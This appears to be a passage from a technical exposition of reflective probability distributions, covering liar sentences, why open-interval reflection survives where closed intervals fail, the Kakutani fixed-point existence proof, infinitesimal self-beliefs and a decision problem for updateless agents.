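The liar sentence G is a good test of the principle because ℙ splits its probability between two incompatible claims about P('G'). With threshold 0.3, ℙ assigns 0.7 to "P('G') ≥ 0.3". This probability is positive, so the principle gives ℙ(G) ≥ 0.3. ℙ assigns the remaining 0.3 to "P('G') < 0.3", which implies "P('G') ≤ 0.3", so that sentence also has positive probability and ℙ(G) ≤ 0.3. Together the two bounds give ℙ(G) = 0.3, which is correct. An observer who knew only the probabilities ℙ assigns to sentences about P could recover ℙ(G) exactly,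 although ℙ does not assign probability 1 to that value.

Maurmann describes this as ℙ being able to trust its own judgements about closed conditions such as "at least a". The comparison is with Löb's theorem, which implies that a theory T cannot prove in general that what it proves is true. Here, whenever ℙ assigns nonzero probability to a closed claim about one of its own probabilities, the claim is true. This trust covers only the probability of φ, not φ itself, so ℙ may be right that it assigns 0.99 to a sentence that is false. This property of ℙ is also proved from outside ℙ, and ℙ need not assign probability 1 to having it.

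### Demski's objection

The researcher Abram Demski was uneasy that the principle goes in only one direction. In the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, he compared it with theories of truth that try to avoid the liar paradox by keeping only one direction of Tarski's equivalence "φ if and only if True('φ')".

Keeping only the conditional "if φ, then True('φ')" gives what he called a glut theory, which counts too much as true. The ordinary liar λ is equivalent to "not True('λ')". If True('λ') failed, λ would hold, and the conditional would give True('λ'), a contradiction. So True('λ') holds, which makes λ false. Since "not λ" holds, the conditional also gives True('not λ'). The predicate therefore applies to both λ and its negation.

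A theory that keeps only "if True('φ'), then φ" is a gap theory, which counts too little as true. If True('λ') held, then λ would hold, and so True('λ') would fail, which is a contradiction. Therefore True('λ') fails, and λ holds without counting as true. "Not λ" does not count as true either, because then it would hold, contradicting λ. Demski acknowledged that the division into gluts and gaps is an oversimplification.

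Open-interval reflection has the same form as the first half, since it goes from a fact to certainty of that fact. A predicate that applies to every sentence satisfies the first half trivially but conveys no information. Demski asked whether ℙ could satisfy open-interval reflection in the same way. If ℙ assigned probability 1 to "a < P('φ') < b" for all a, b and φ, it would satisfy the principle, but its certainty about an interval would be uninformative.

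Christiano replied that coherence prevents this. P('φ') has a single value in each complete theory, so no theory can contain both "P('φ') < 1/3" and "P('φ') > 2/3", and ℙ cannot assign probability 1 to both. With a truth predicate, by contrast, True('φ') and True('not φ') can hold together unless some axiom forbids it, because they are claims about two different codes. Christiano also pointed to the closed-interval principle as the missing second half, and Demski accepted the answer.

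The answer relies on P being a function symbol. A later post, *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, replaces P with a relation between two rational numbers and a sentence, read as "the probability of the sentence lies between the two numbers". Such a relation could hold for every pair of rational numbers and every sentence, which would bring back Demski's trivial solution. The post's definition of a standard theory excludes this by requiring the relation to agree with some function from sentences to numbers in [0, 1].

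### Too many strict claims and too few non-strict ones

Demski then tried to recover a converse that uses the same open intervals as the reflection principle. Suppose ℙ assigns probability 1 to P('φ') lying in (a, b), but ℙ(φ) lies outside that interval. He argued that ℙ would then also assign probability 1 to P('φ') lying in some open interval around ℙ(φ) that does not overlap (a, b), which would make ℙ incoherent.

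Another participant pointed out that the argument doesn't rule out ℙ(φ) being exactly a or exactly b. Each endpoint lies outside (a, b), but every open interval around it overlaps (a, b). The argument therefore proves only that ℙ(φ) lies in the closed interval [a, b].

The liar with threshold 1 is such a case, since ℙ assigns probability 1 to P('G') lying in (−1, 1), while the true value is the endpoint 1. This was a contradiction under two-way reflection but is only an error under open-interval reflection. The error is smaller than any positive margin because, for each rational number below 1, such as 0.999, ℙ also assigns probability 1 to P('G') being above that number.

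Demski concluded that the glut he had suspected is real but tiny. ℙ accepts more strict inequalities, such as "P('φ') < a", than are true of it, and an outsider should read each of them as "at most a". Christiano agreed and added that there is a matching gap, because ℙ accepts fewer non-strict inequalities, such as "P('φ') ≥ a", than are true of it. For any rational a, open-interval reflection and coherence leave these possibilities:

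| True value of ℙ(φ) | ℙ(P('φ') < a) | ℙ(P('φ') ≥ a) |
|---|---|---|
| Below a | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly a | x, for some x from 0 to 1 | 1 − x |
| Above a | 0 | 1 |

Only the middle row leaves x free. There, the strict claim about ℙ is false and the non-strict claim is true. A distribution that knew its own probabilities exactly would have x = 0. The liar sentence with threshold 0.3 has x = 0.3, so ℙ is unsure of the non-strict claim even though it is true. With threshold 1, x = 1, so ℙ is certain of the false claim and assigns probability 0 to the true one.

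"P('φ') < a" and "P('φ') ≥ a" are negations of each other, so the probabilities ℙ gives them always sum to 1. The glut, which is the probability ℙ wrongly gives to the first, therefore equals the gap, which is the probability missing from the second. In a glut theory of truth, by contrast, the truth predicate applies to both a sentence and its negation, and applying to one does not make it apply any less to the other.

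Christiano said that he would have preferred exact statements but considered the limitation modest. He never relies on exact comparisons between floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers that computers calculate with, when he writes programs. Another reader worried about "leaving money on the table" but said an infinitesimal error would be satisfactory if one knew that nothing better was possible. Demski wanted the converse, which is the right-to-left half of two-way reflection, but the liar sentence with threshold 1 rules it out for every reflective ℙ.

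## Why do open intervals work when closed ones fail?

A reader of the draft asked whether the principle could hold in both directions with closed intervals. One of the draft's authors replied in the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that they had tried closed intervals "a fair bit" without luck. More attempts would not have helped, because closed intervals already fail in one direction.

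### Closed and half-open intervals

Closed-interval reflection demands that for every sentence φ of L' and all rational numbers a and b with a ≤ b,

if a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b, then ℙ(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) = 1.

Let G be the probabilistic liar with threshold p, where 0 < p ≤ 1.

1. Suppose ℙ(G) is p or more. Then it lies in [p, 2], so ℙ is certain that P('G') ≥ p. That is the negation of G, so ℙ(G) = 0, which is less than p.
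2. Suppose ℙ(G) is below p. Choose a rational number r with ℙ(G) ≤ r < p. Then ℙ(G) lies in [−1, r], so ℙ is certain that P('G') ≤ r, and therefore that P('G') < p. That is G, so ℙ(G) = 1, which is not below p.

If a and b are equal, the closed interval [a, b] contains a single number, so closed-interval reflection includes exact-value reflection for every rational probability. Allowing only wide intervals does not avoid the contradiction, because [p, 2] and [−1, r] are enough for the proof and both have length at least 1. The proof depends on [p, 2] including its endpoint p.

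Half-open intervals [a, b), which include the lower endpoint but not the upper, give a contradiction with the same liar sentence. If ℙ(G) is at least p, it lies in [p, 2), so ℙ(G) must be 0. If ℙ(G) is below p, it lies in [−1, p), so ℙ(G) must be 1.

For intervals (a, b], which include the upper endpoint, G does not lead to a contradiction. ℙ(G) can equal p while ℙ assigns probability 1 to "P('G') is at most p", as long as ℙ assigns probability p to "P('G') < p" and 1 − p to "P('G') = p". This version is refuted by a slightly different sentence K, which T proves equivalent to "P('K') is at most p", where 0 ≤ p < 1. If ℙ(K) is at most p, it lies in (−1, p], so ℙ must assign K probability 1, which is above p. If ℙ(K) is above p, it lies in (p, 2], so ℙ must assign K probability 0, which is not above p.

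| Principle | Sentence that refutes it | Thresholds for which it does |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-value reflection | "My probability is below p" | 0 < p ≤ 1 |
| Two-way reflection with open intervals | "My probability is below p" | p = 1 |
| One-way reflection with [a, b] | "My probability is below p" | 0 < p ≤ 1 |
| One-way reflection with [a, b) | "My probability is below p" | 0 < p ≤ 1 |
| One-way reflection with (a, b] | "My probability is at most p" | 0 ≤ p < 1 |
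| One-way reflection with (a, b), which is open-interval reflection | None | None |

The closed and half-open versions can be refuted in the same way. Let C be any set of numbers that L' can describe and that contains 1 but not 0. Suppose that, for every sentence φ, ℙ assigns "P('φ') is in C" probability 1 if ℙ(φ) is in C and probability 0 if it is not. Take a sentence J equivalent to "P('J') is not in C". If ℙ(J) is in C, then "P('J') is in C" has probability 1, so ℙ(J) = 0, which is not in C. If ℙ(J) is not in C, then "P('J') is in C" has probability 0, so ℙ(J) = 1, which is in C. Both cases are contradictory, so ℙ(J) cannot have any value.

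Half-open intervals allow such a set because [−1, p) and [p, 2) together cover every possible probability without overlapping. Open intervals do not allow one because, by a basic fact of topology, an interval of the real line cannot be divided into two non-empty open sets with nothing left over. For example, (−1, p) and (p, 2) leave out p.

### The jump over the diagonal

*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts a story from the philosopher Hilary Greaves that makes the problem easy to draw. Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss promotes only people who seem to lack confidence, and Alice cannot hide how confident she is. She will get the promotion if and only if her degree of belief that she will get it is below 1/2.

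Suppose someone tells Alice, correctly and exactly, that her degree of belief that she will be promoted is x. She should then assign probability 1 to being promoted if x is below 1/2, and probability 0 if x is 1/2 or more. The graph of this probability against x is a horizontal line at height 1 that drops to 0 at x = 1/2. The probability she should assign equals x only where the graph meets the diagonal, the line on which the height equals x. They never meet, because the graph is above the diagonal until x = 1/2 and below it from there on.

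The graph for the liar G is the same, with p in place of 1/2. It jumps over the diagonal at x = p, and open-interval reflection fills in the jump.

Suppose the reported value is exactly p. Open-interval reflection then requires certainty that P('G') is above every rational number below p and below every rational number above p. Two kinds of complete theory satisfy this. In the first, P('G') equals p and G is false. In the second, P('G') is less than p by an infinitesimal and G is true. The second kind is consistent because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the statements "P('G') > a", where a is a rational number below p. For any finite set of these statements, some ordinary fraction just below p satisfies them all along with "P('G') < p". A distribution that gives weight t to a theory of the second kind and 1 − t to one of the first assigns probability t to G. Since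 t can be any number from 0 to 1, the graph now has a vertical line at x = p, which crosses the diagonal at height p.

Each half-open version fills the jump for one of the sentences G and K but not for the other:

| Intervals | Possible probabilities of G when x = p | Possible probabilities of K when x = p |
|---|---|---|
| [a, b] | 0 only | 1 only |
| [a, b) | 0 only | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| (a, b] | Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 only |
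| (a, b) | Anything from 0 to 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 |

A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* recalled an electronic version of this. A NOT gate turns a low voltage into a high one and a high voltage into a low one. The commenter once short-circuited a NOT gate by connecting its output to its input, half expecting it to oscillate, but it settled at a voltage in between. A real gate's output falls steeply but continuously as its input rises, so its graph has to cross the diagonal, where output equals input.

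Computer scientists have filled the same jump by randomising. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses reflective oracles, which answer whether a given randomised program outputs 1 with a probability above a given rational number. The program may itself consult the oracle, so one can write a program that asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. No oracle could answer every question of this kind correctly. But the definition lets the oracle answer at random when the program's probability is exactly the number in the question. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed.

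### The existence theorem

The picture deals with one sentence at a time. A reflective distribution must satisfy the principle for every sentence of L' at once, and a change in what it believes about one sentence's probability can change the probabilities of many others. The draft handles all of them together with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which generalises the picture to many dimensions:

Let A be a non-empty, compact, convex set, and let f assign to each point x of A a non-empty, convex subset f(x) of A. If the graph of f is closed, then some point x belongs to its own set f(x).

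A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. In this setting, a set is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to one of its members. The graph of f is the set of all pairs (x, y) with y in f(x), and it is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its pairs. For a single liar, A is the set of numbers from 0 to 1, and f(x) is the set of heights of the graph at x.

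Kakutani's original theorem covers only spaces with finitely many dimensions, but a distribution over L' has one coordinate for each of infinitely many sentences. Glicksberg and Fan extended the theorem to infinitely many dimensions, and we use the version in Aliprantis and Border's textbook *Infinite Dimensional Analysis* without proving it.

Let A be the set of coherent distributions over L' that assign probability 1 to T. A sequence of distributions ℙ₁, ℙ₂, … converges to ℙ if, for each sentence φ, the numbers ℙ₁(φ), ℙ₂(φ), … converge to ℙ(φ). A has the properties that the theorem needs:

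- It is non-empty, because T is consistent and we can put all the weight on one complete consistent theory that contains T.
- It is convex, because a weighted average of two coherent distributions comes from the same weighted average of their measures.
- It is compact. Given any sequence in A, we can choose a subsequence along which the probabilities of the first sentence converge, then a subsequence of that for the second sentence, and so on. Taking the first term of the first subsequence, the second term of the second, and so on gives a sequence that converges for every sentence. The limit is coherent because the rules of coherence are equations between finitely many probabilities, and such equations survive in the limit.

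Next we define the map f. For any ℙ in A, the open-interval facts of ℙ are the sentences a < P('φ') < b, for every φ and all rational a and b with a < ℙ(φ) < b. Let f(ℙ) be the set of all distributions in A that assign probability 1 to all of these facts. Their own probabilities may differ from ℙ's. ℙ is reflective if it belongs to f(ℙ), meaning that it assigns probability 1 to its own open-interval facts. The theorem gives such a ℙ if f satisfies the remaining conditions.

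The set f(ℙ) has to be non-empty even if ℙ is badly wrong about itself. Proving this takes a little more than proving that A is non-empty, although the *Walkthrough* treats the two as the same point, because T must be consistent with all the open-interval facts of ℙ. Any finite collection of these facts mentions only finitely many sentences φ. For each φ, the intervals in the collection all contain ℙ(φ), so they overlap, and we can pick a rational number in the overlap. We then take a model of T and let P return these numbers at the codes of those sentences. The axioms of T remain true because none of them contains P, and the facts in the collection are true as well. Every finite collection is therefore consistent with T, and since a proof of a contradiction can use only finitely many facts, all of them together are too. Putting all the weight on a complete theory that contains T and these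 facts gives a member of f(ℙ).

This step would fail if T had the wrong axioms about P. Suppose T contained the axiom "P('0 = 0') < 1/2". Every coherent ℙ assigns probability 1 to 0 = 0, so "0.9 < P('0 = 0') < 2" is always one of its open-interval facts. No distribution could be certain of both, so f(ℙ) would be empty for every ℙ. One reader still wanted to let T mention P, because set theory has an axiom scheme for forming new sets, and the draft did not allow P in that scheme's conditions. The reader proposed requiring only that T be consistent with the open-interval facts of every coherent distribution. One author agreed that this seemed likely to work.

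Each f(ℙ) is also convex, because all its members assign probability 1 to the same facts about ℙ, and so does any weighted average of them. The set of all reflective distributions is not convex. Let T be Peano arithmetic, and let φ be the sentence expressing its consistency. T neither proves nor refutes φ, so we can apply the theorem once to T with φ as an extra axiom and once to T with "not φ". This gives one reflective distribution with ℙ(φ) = 1 and another with ℙ(φ) = 0. Their equal mixture assigns φ probability 1/2, but it assigns probability 1/2 to P('φ') being near 1 and 1/2 to its being near 0, so it is not reflective.

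### Why the graph is closed

Only the last condition requires the intervals to be open. Suppose that ℙ₁, ℙ₂, … converge to ℙ, that ℙ₁\*, ℙ₂\*, … converge to ℙ\*, and that each ℙₙ\* belongs to f(ℙₙ), meaning that ℙₙ\* is certain of the open-interval facts about ℙₙ. We have to show that ℙ\* belongs to f(ℙ), meaning that ℙ\* is certain of the open-interval facts about ℙ.

Any such fact has the form a < P('φ') < b, where ℙ(φ) lies strictly between a and b. ℙ(φ) is therefore some positive distance from the nearer endpoint. For example, if ℙ(φ) = 0.7 and the interval is (0.69, 0.71), the distance is 0.01. Since ℙₙ(φ) converges to ℙ(φ), it eventually stays closer to ℙ(φ) than that, and so stays inside the interval. From then on, a < P('φ') < b is also an open-interval fact of ℙₙ, so ℙₙ\* assigns it probability 1. The limit of these probabilities is 1, so ℙ\* also assigns the fact probability 1.

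The argument depends on the interval being open because when the limit of a sequence lies in an open interval, so do all its terms from some point on. This can fail for a closed interval. For example, the numbers 0.3 − 1/n converge to 0.3, which satisfies "at least 0.3", but every one of them is below 0.3.

With the liar sentence G, this makes the theorem's last condition fail. Suppose G has threshold 0.3 and the definition of f uses closed-interval facts instead of open-interval ones. T has no axioms about P, so it has a complete extension that contains G and another that contains "not G". For n = 4, 5, 6, …, let ℙₙ put weight 0.3 − 1/n on the first and the rest on the second. Then ℙₙ(G) = 0.3 − 1/n, and the distributions converge to a ℙ with ℙ(G) = 0.3.

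Every member of f(ℙₙ) now assigns probability 1 to P('G') = 0.3 − 1/n, which is below 0.3, and so it also assigns probability 1 to G. Choose one member ℙₙ\* for each n. By compactness, some subsequence converges to a distribution ℙ\*, and ℙ\*(G) = 1. But ℙ(G) lies in [0.3, 2], so every member of f(ℙ) must assign probability 1 to P('G') ≥ 0.3 and probability 0 to G. ℙ\* is therefore not in f(ℙ), and the graph of f is not closed. The distributions ℙₙ\* did not have to assign probability 1 to P('G') ≥ 0.3, because only the limit ℙ gives G a probability in that closed interval. The closed version of f satisfies all the other conditions of Kakutani's theorem, so the proof fails only because the graph is not closed.

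With open intervals, ℙ\* does belong to f(ℙ). Approaching 0.3 from above instead, with ℙₙ(G) = 0.3 + 1/n, gives another member of f(ℙ), which assigns probability 0 to G. Since f(ℙ) is convex, it also contains, for every probability in between, a distribution that assigns that probability to G. The conditions of the theorem thus require the same vertical line that filled the jump in the picture.

The draft first proved this step differently. A reader suggested the proof with convergent sequences, and one author found it cleaner and adopted it.

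### The theorem as first printed

The theorem as first printed covered only sentences of L, so a reader could call it trivial. Proving it for those sentences doesn't require a fixed-point theorem, because one can start with any coherent distribution over L and add statements about P that match its values without changing those values.

Adding statements about P changes the probabilities of sentences in L' that contain P, and P has to match these probabilities too. The liar sentence G is the simplest example, since the probabilities ℙ assigns to statements about P('G') determine ℙ(G). The proof needs a fixed-point theorem because of this circularity. The misprint was only a missing prime mark on L', and the paper's proof already covered every sentence of L', as the map f above does.

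### Can one define or compute such a distribution?

The same reader also objected that the theorem does not show ℙ to be definable in L, and suspected that the draft avoided the paradox by using a metalanguage, a second language for talking about the first. We do describe ℙ from outside L', and Kakutani's theorem establishes only that a suitable ℙ exists, without giving a formula or procedure that produces one.

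No program can compute ℙ(φ) to within 0.1 for every sentence φ. Suppose one could. We could then sort all sentences into two classes, "high" if the computed value is above 1/2 and "low" otherwise. Every sentence that T proves has probability 1 and would be high, and every sentence that T refutes has probability 0 and would be low.

But no program can sort sentences in this way. Arithmetic can describe what a program does, so the diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that T proves equivalent to "the program sorts 'D' as low". If the program sorts D as low, T can prove this step by step from the computation. T then proves D, so the program should have sorted D as high. If the program sorts D as high, T can prove that too. T then refutes D, so the program should have sorted D as low.

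This argument uses only coherence and does not involve P. Weakening the principle in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* to require less than complete certainty would not make ℙ computable, because ℙ would still have to assign probability 1 to everything that T proves.

The objection has a better answer if the distribution only has to be definable, which is a weaker requirement than computability. Christiano asked whether a formula of the original language could define a distribution that is reflective about that same formula, so that no special symbol P is needed. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, a post that reports joint work with Sam Eisenstat, constructs such a distribution using the same map f, with the formula in place of P.

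The hard part is again showing that f(ℙ) is never empty. T has no axioms about the symbol P, but it might prove facts about the values that a formula defines. If T proved that the formula gives some sentence the value 0.2, no distribution that assigns probability 1 to T could also assign probability 1 to the claim that this value is near 0.7.

To prevent this, the formula describes a function that first searches for a proof in T that its own values do not fit some finite description, such as "the first sentence gets a value between 0.6 and 0.8". If it finds one, it takes values that fit the description. If no such proof exists, it takes its values from a fixed point of f. There may be many fixed points, so it chooses the one that gives the first sentence the smallest probability, breaking ties by the smallest probability for the second sentence, and so on.

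If T is consistent, the search never succeeds. Suppose it found a proof that the function's values do not fit a certain description. The function would then take values that do fit, and T could prove this, so T would both prove and refute the same statement. T therefore cannot rule out any finite description of the function's values. By the same finite-collection argument as before, f(ℙ) is never empty. Kakutani's theorem then gives a fixed point, and the formula defines a reflective distribution.

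Picking the smallest fixed point takes the resources of set theory. A second version in the post replaces this step with a computation that consults a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program ever stops. The resulting distribution is definable in arithmetic and limit-computable, so a real program can approximate any of its probabilities through a series of guesses that eventually settles down, although nobody can tell in general when it has. The post calls this roughly optimal, since a fully computable coherent distribution is impossible. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* proves that reflective oracles can be limit-computable too. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) extends that work and uses the oracles to construct a limit-computable agent with consistent beliefs about its own future choices.

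T can prove very little about the definable distribution, because the construction depends on T being unable to rule out any finite pattern of values. The post describes the method as technical rather than fundamental, and describes this limitation as unfortunate because it weakens the main reason for wanting a definition, which was to let T reason about the particular distribution. A commenter was less troubled, arguing that one can observe the distribution's actual probabilities and condition on them, as long as the distribution is not certain of falsehoods about itself.

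## What does the distribution believe about its own exact values?

Every reflective distribution assigns probability 1 to at least one false sentence about itself. The liar with threshold 1 has probability exactly 1, yet ℙ assigns probability 1 to the claim that the liar's probability is below 1. Exact claims, meaning sentences of the form P('φ') = q for a rational number q, show how far such errors can go.

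Setting both endpoints of the closed-interval principle to q shows that ℙ gives probability 0 to the claim P('φ') = q unless ℙ(φ) = q. The probability ℙ gives to the correct exact claim depends on φ, and sometimes on which reflective distribution we choose.

The sentence 0 = 0 has probability 1. We can add the axiom P('0 = 0') = 1 to T, and the existence proof still works, because every open interval that contains the true probability contains 1. The resulting ℙ assigns probability 1 to a statement of its exact value for 0 = 0. We could instead add the axiom P('0 = 0') < 1, because every open interval around 1 also contains numbers just below 1. Both distributions satisfy open-interval reflection, although the second assigns probability 1 to a false statement about its own value for 0 = 0. If we prefer the first, we can use the same argument to add P('φ') = 1 for every sentence φ that T proves.

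A reflective distribution can know many of its probabilities exactly, but never those of liar sentences. If G is the liar with threshold p, ℙ assigns probability 1 − p to "P('G') ≥ p". The exact claim P('G') = p implies this, so its probability is at most 1 − p. That limit is 0.7 for threshold 0.3, 0.1 for threshold 0.9, and 0 for threshold 1.

### The liars at 0 and 1

The errors are plainest at probabilities 0 and 1. In the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a reader named tickli considered a sentence Z that T proves equivalent to "P('Z') = 0".

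Z has probability 0 for the same reason as H, the sentence used earlier against two-way reflection. If ℙ(Z) were positive, ℙ would assign probability 1 to P('Z') being positive, and so to Z being false. Since ℙ(Z) = 0, ℙ assigns probability 1 to P('Z') not being 0. By open-interval reflection, it also assigns probability 1 to P('Z') < 1/n for every n.

Reflection still allows P('Z') to be a negative infinitesimal, but we can rule that out by adding an axiom that all values of P lie between 0 and 1 inclusive. The existence proof still works because we can always choose the values for P from that range. ℙ then assigns probability 1 to P('Z') being above 0 and below 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, while the true value is 0.

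The liar sentence G with threshold 1 is the mirror image of this case. ℙ assigns probability 1 to P('G') < 1 and, for every n, to P('G') > 1 − 1/n. The exact claim P('G') = 1 is true of ℙ, but ℙ assigns it probability 0.

One reader worried that the problem was worse: if ℙ(G) = 1, then P('G') = 1, so the system could prove not-G, which would then be a theorem with probability 0. Christiano replied that we can prove that G has probability 1, but the system can't. ℙ(G) = 1 is a fact about the function ℙ, and the reflection principle turns it only into bounds on P('G') within the language. Those bounds are compatible with P('G') < 1.

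### Infinitesimals inside the models

No ordinary number is above 0 and below 1/n for every n, but the sentences in question refer to whatever numbers a model of the theory contains, which may include such a number.

For each positive whole number n, the complete theories that lack the sentence "P('Z') < 1/n" have total weight 0 under μ. Because μ is countably additive, the union of this sequence of sets also has weight 0. So all complete theories outside a set of weight 0 contain "P('Z') > 0" together with "P('Z') < 1/n" for every n. In any model of such a theory, the value of P('Z') is a positive infinitesimal.

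These models still satisfy every axiom of T. If T includes Peano arithmetic, it proves that every positive fraction is larger than 1/n for some whole number n. This is also true in the model, but for P('Z'), n must be larger than every ordinary whole number. Models with such extra whole numbers are called non-standard. Logicians knew of them long before the draft, and in the 1960s Abraham Robinson used similar models to make the infinitesimals of early calculus rigorous.

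Infinitesimals usually enter probability theory for a different reason. Wenmackers's *Infinitesimal Probabilities* opens with a quoted example of a dart thrown at the interval from 0 to 1. The probability of hitting a given point can't be a positive real number, but a probability of 0 seems to mean that the dart can't land there. Some theories therefore give the point an infinitesimal probability. In a reflective distribution, by contrast, every value of ℙ is an ordinary real number, and infinitesimals occur only in the values that models give to the symbol P.

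*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses the liar with threshold 1 to prove a general version of the result. It calls a complete theory standard if the theory contains all the truths of ordinary arithmetic and its statements about probability match some function from sentences to real numbers between 0 and 1. Every reflective distribution over a theory that includes Peano arithmetic gives weight 0 to any set of standard theories. That function can be ℙ itself, so even the theory that describes ℙ exactly gets weight 0.

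The post traces this to countable additivity. It starts with a reflective ℙ whose base theory consists of what all standard theories have in common, then builds a second measure that puts all its weight on standard theories. This measure gives each sentence the same probability as ℙ and satisfies the same open-interval condition, but it is only finitely additive, meaning its weights are guaranteed to add up correctly only for finitely many non-overlapping sets at a time.

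The liar sentence G with threshold 1 shows that the second measure is not countably additive. In each standard theory that contains G, the probability of G is below 1 by some positive real amount. For every positive integer n, the theories in which this gap is at least 1/n have total weight 0. Together, these countably many sets of weight 0 include every standard theory that contains G, and those theories have total weight 1. The statistician Bruno de Finetti, in a passage that Wenmackers quotes, denied that this is absurd. Most probability theory forbids it, though, and forbidding it here requires models with infinitesimals.

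### The nearest ordinary number

In non-standard analysis, every number that is not infinitely large is infinitesimally close to exactly one ordinary real number, called its standard part. For example, if δ is a positive infinitesimal, the standard part of 0.3 − δ is 0.3.

A participant in the 2013 discussion suggested thinking of a reflective ℙ's value for a sentence φ as the standard part of P('φ'), the value given by the symbol P. Open-interval reflection gives each open-interval fact about ℙ probability 1. There are only countably many sentences and rational intervals, so almost every complete theory contains all of these facts. In a model of such a theory, P('φ') lies above every rational number below ℙ(φ) and below every rational number above it. The two therefore differ by at most an infinitesimal, so ℙ(φ) is the standard part of P('φ').

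The converse also holds. Suppose almost every model gives P('φ') a value with standard part ℙ(φ). If ℙ(φ) lies in an open interval (a, b), an infinitesimal change can't move it out of the interval, so ℙ assigns probability 1 to a < P('φ') < b. Open-interval reflection is therefore equivalent to the following condition: in almost every model, P('φ') rounded to the nearest real number equals ℙ(φ) for every sentence φ. The infinitesimal remainder can differ between models. For the liar sentence with threshold 0.3, the models in which the remainder is negative have total weight 0.3.

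The participant then supposed that one of these non-standard models describes the real world, and suggested how that could be. The agent might compute an endless sequence of approximations to its probabilities, with P standing for the whole sequence instead of its limit. Suppose the approximations for the liar with threshold 1 are 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. Each is below 1, but their limit is 1. A construction called an ultrapower turns whole sequences into numbers, and it turns this one into a number infinitesimally below 1. On this picture, ℙ(G) is the limit, which is 1, and "P('G') < 1" is true of every approximation.

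The participant called the picture handwavy. An ultrapower needs an ultrafilter, a rule for which sets of stages count as nearly all of them. If the approximations alternated between just above and just below a threshold, the ultrafilter would put the value on one side, and nothing about the agent seems to determine which.

### No single theory has positive probability

tickli's observation about Z prompted a question from one of the draft's authors: can a reflective distribution give any single model positive probability? The author guessed that it can't, and tickli sketched a proof that works by splitting sentences into smaller and smaller parts.

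Let φ be a sentence with positive probability q, and choose a rational number p between q/3 and 2q/3. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that T proves equivalent to

φ and P('φ and D') < p.

Since D implies φ, the sentence "φ and D" is equivalent to D. Call its probability x.

- If x were below p, ℙ would be certain that P('φ and D') < p. D would then have the same probability as φ, so x would be q, which is above p.
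- If x were above p, ℙ would be certain that P('φ and D') > p. D would then have probability 0, which is below p.

So x is exactly p. D is a liar sentence restricted to the cases where φ holds, and it splits them into two parts with probabilities p and q − p, both less than 2q/3.

Any complete theory S contains the sentence 0 = 0, which has probability 1, so we can start with that as φ. S also contains either D or its negation, so it contains one of the two parts. We then split that part in the same way and repeat. After n rounds, S contains a sentence with probability less than (2/3)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. The weight of S can't exceed the probability of any sentence it contains, so that weight must be 0.

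Many of the coherent distributions used as examples so far put all their weight on one or two complete theories. Those distributions cannot be reflective, because a reflective distribution gives each complete theory weight 0. By countable additivity, it also gives any countable list of complete theories total weight 0, so it must spread its weight over uncountably many.

### A choice between two options

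An infinitesimal error seems harmless in practice unless an agent divides one infinitesimal by another, which can give an ordinary number of any size. If the agent only uses the values of P to compare a bet worth about 9 with a sure payment of 5, changing the 9 by an infinitesimal won't affect the choice.

A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* found a decision problem in which this happens. Let G be the liar with threshold 0.1. An agent can choose between two options:

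- Option A pays 10 if G is false and 0 if G is true.
- Option B pays 5 whatever happens.

Since ℙ(G) = 0.1, option A should be worth about 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the agent should take it. But the commenter had in mind an agent based on updateless decision theory, which treats the agent's choice as the output of a program that the agent can itself reason about. The version at issue computes the expected payoff of each option conditional on taking it. For option A it needs the probability of G given that the agent takes A, which is the ratio

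P('G and the agent takes A') / P('the agent takes A').

Suppose ℙ is certain that the agent takes B. Then both sentences in the ratio have probability 0, and their values in the models can be infinitesimals. The values might be as follows, where δ is a positive infinitesimal.

| Sentence | Value of ℙ | Value of P in a model |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.1 | Infinitesimally close to 0.1 |
| The agent takes B | 1 | 1 − 10δ |
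| The agent takes A | 0 | 10δ |
| G, and the agent takes A | 0 | 6δ |

Every value of P has the right standard part, so these values don't violate reflection. But the agent's probability for G conditional on taking A is 6δ/10δ = 0.6, so it values option A at 0.4 × 10 = 4. Option B pays 5, so the agent takes B, and the certainty ℙ assigned to that choice was correct. The agent would also take B if the ratio were any other value above 0.5.

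A distribution like this does exist, though the commenter was not sure of it, and the method of the existence proof shows why. We add to T the axioms that P('the agent takes A') is positive and that P('G and the agent takes A') is 0.6 times as large. Given how the agent chooses, these axioms imply that it takes B. Every coherent distribution that assigns probability 1 to the enlarged theory therefore assigns probability 0 to both sentences. Its open-interval facts require the two values of P to be near 0. For any finite number of these requirements, some small enough pair, such as 0.01 and 0.006 or 0.0001 and 0.00006, satisfies them along with the axioms. So the set f(ℙ) is never empty, and the fixed-point theorem applies as before.

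On the other hand, if ℙ were certain that the agent takes A, the ratio would have to be about 0.1, because its denominator would be close to 1 and its numerator close to 0.1. The agent would then value option A at about 9 and take it, so that belief would also be self-fulfilling. The commenter concluded that coherence, certainty of T and reflection together don't determine which distribution an agent should use.

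### Fallenstein's response

Benja Fallenstein, who had also been working on the Löb problem, had run into similar trouble when applying the draft to updateless decision theory, though without making a payoff depend on a liar sentence. Fallenstein tentatively concluded that open-interval reflection is too weak for agents that rely on conditional expected payoffs. ℙ assigns probability 0 to every option the agent doesn't take, and a fact with probability 1 can have any probability conditional on something with probability 0. So if the agent doesn't take A, even an open-interval fact about ℙ might have a probability below 0.9 conditional on taking A.

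Fallenstein thought it would be difficult to fix this by requiring reflection to hold conditional on each option as well. To work out what would happen if it took option A, the agent has to imagine a world in which it does. If the distribution were still reflective in that world, it would imply that A is not the best option there. But the agent takes only the option it evaluates as best, so it would not take A, which contradicts the assumption that it does.

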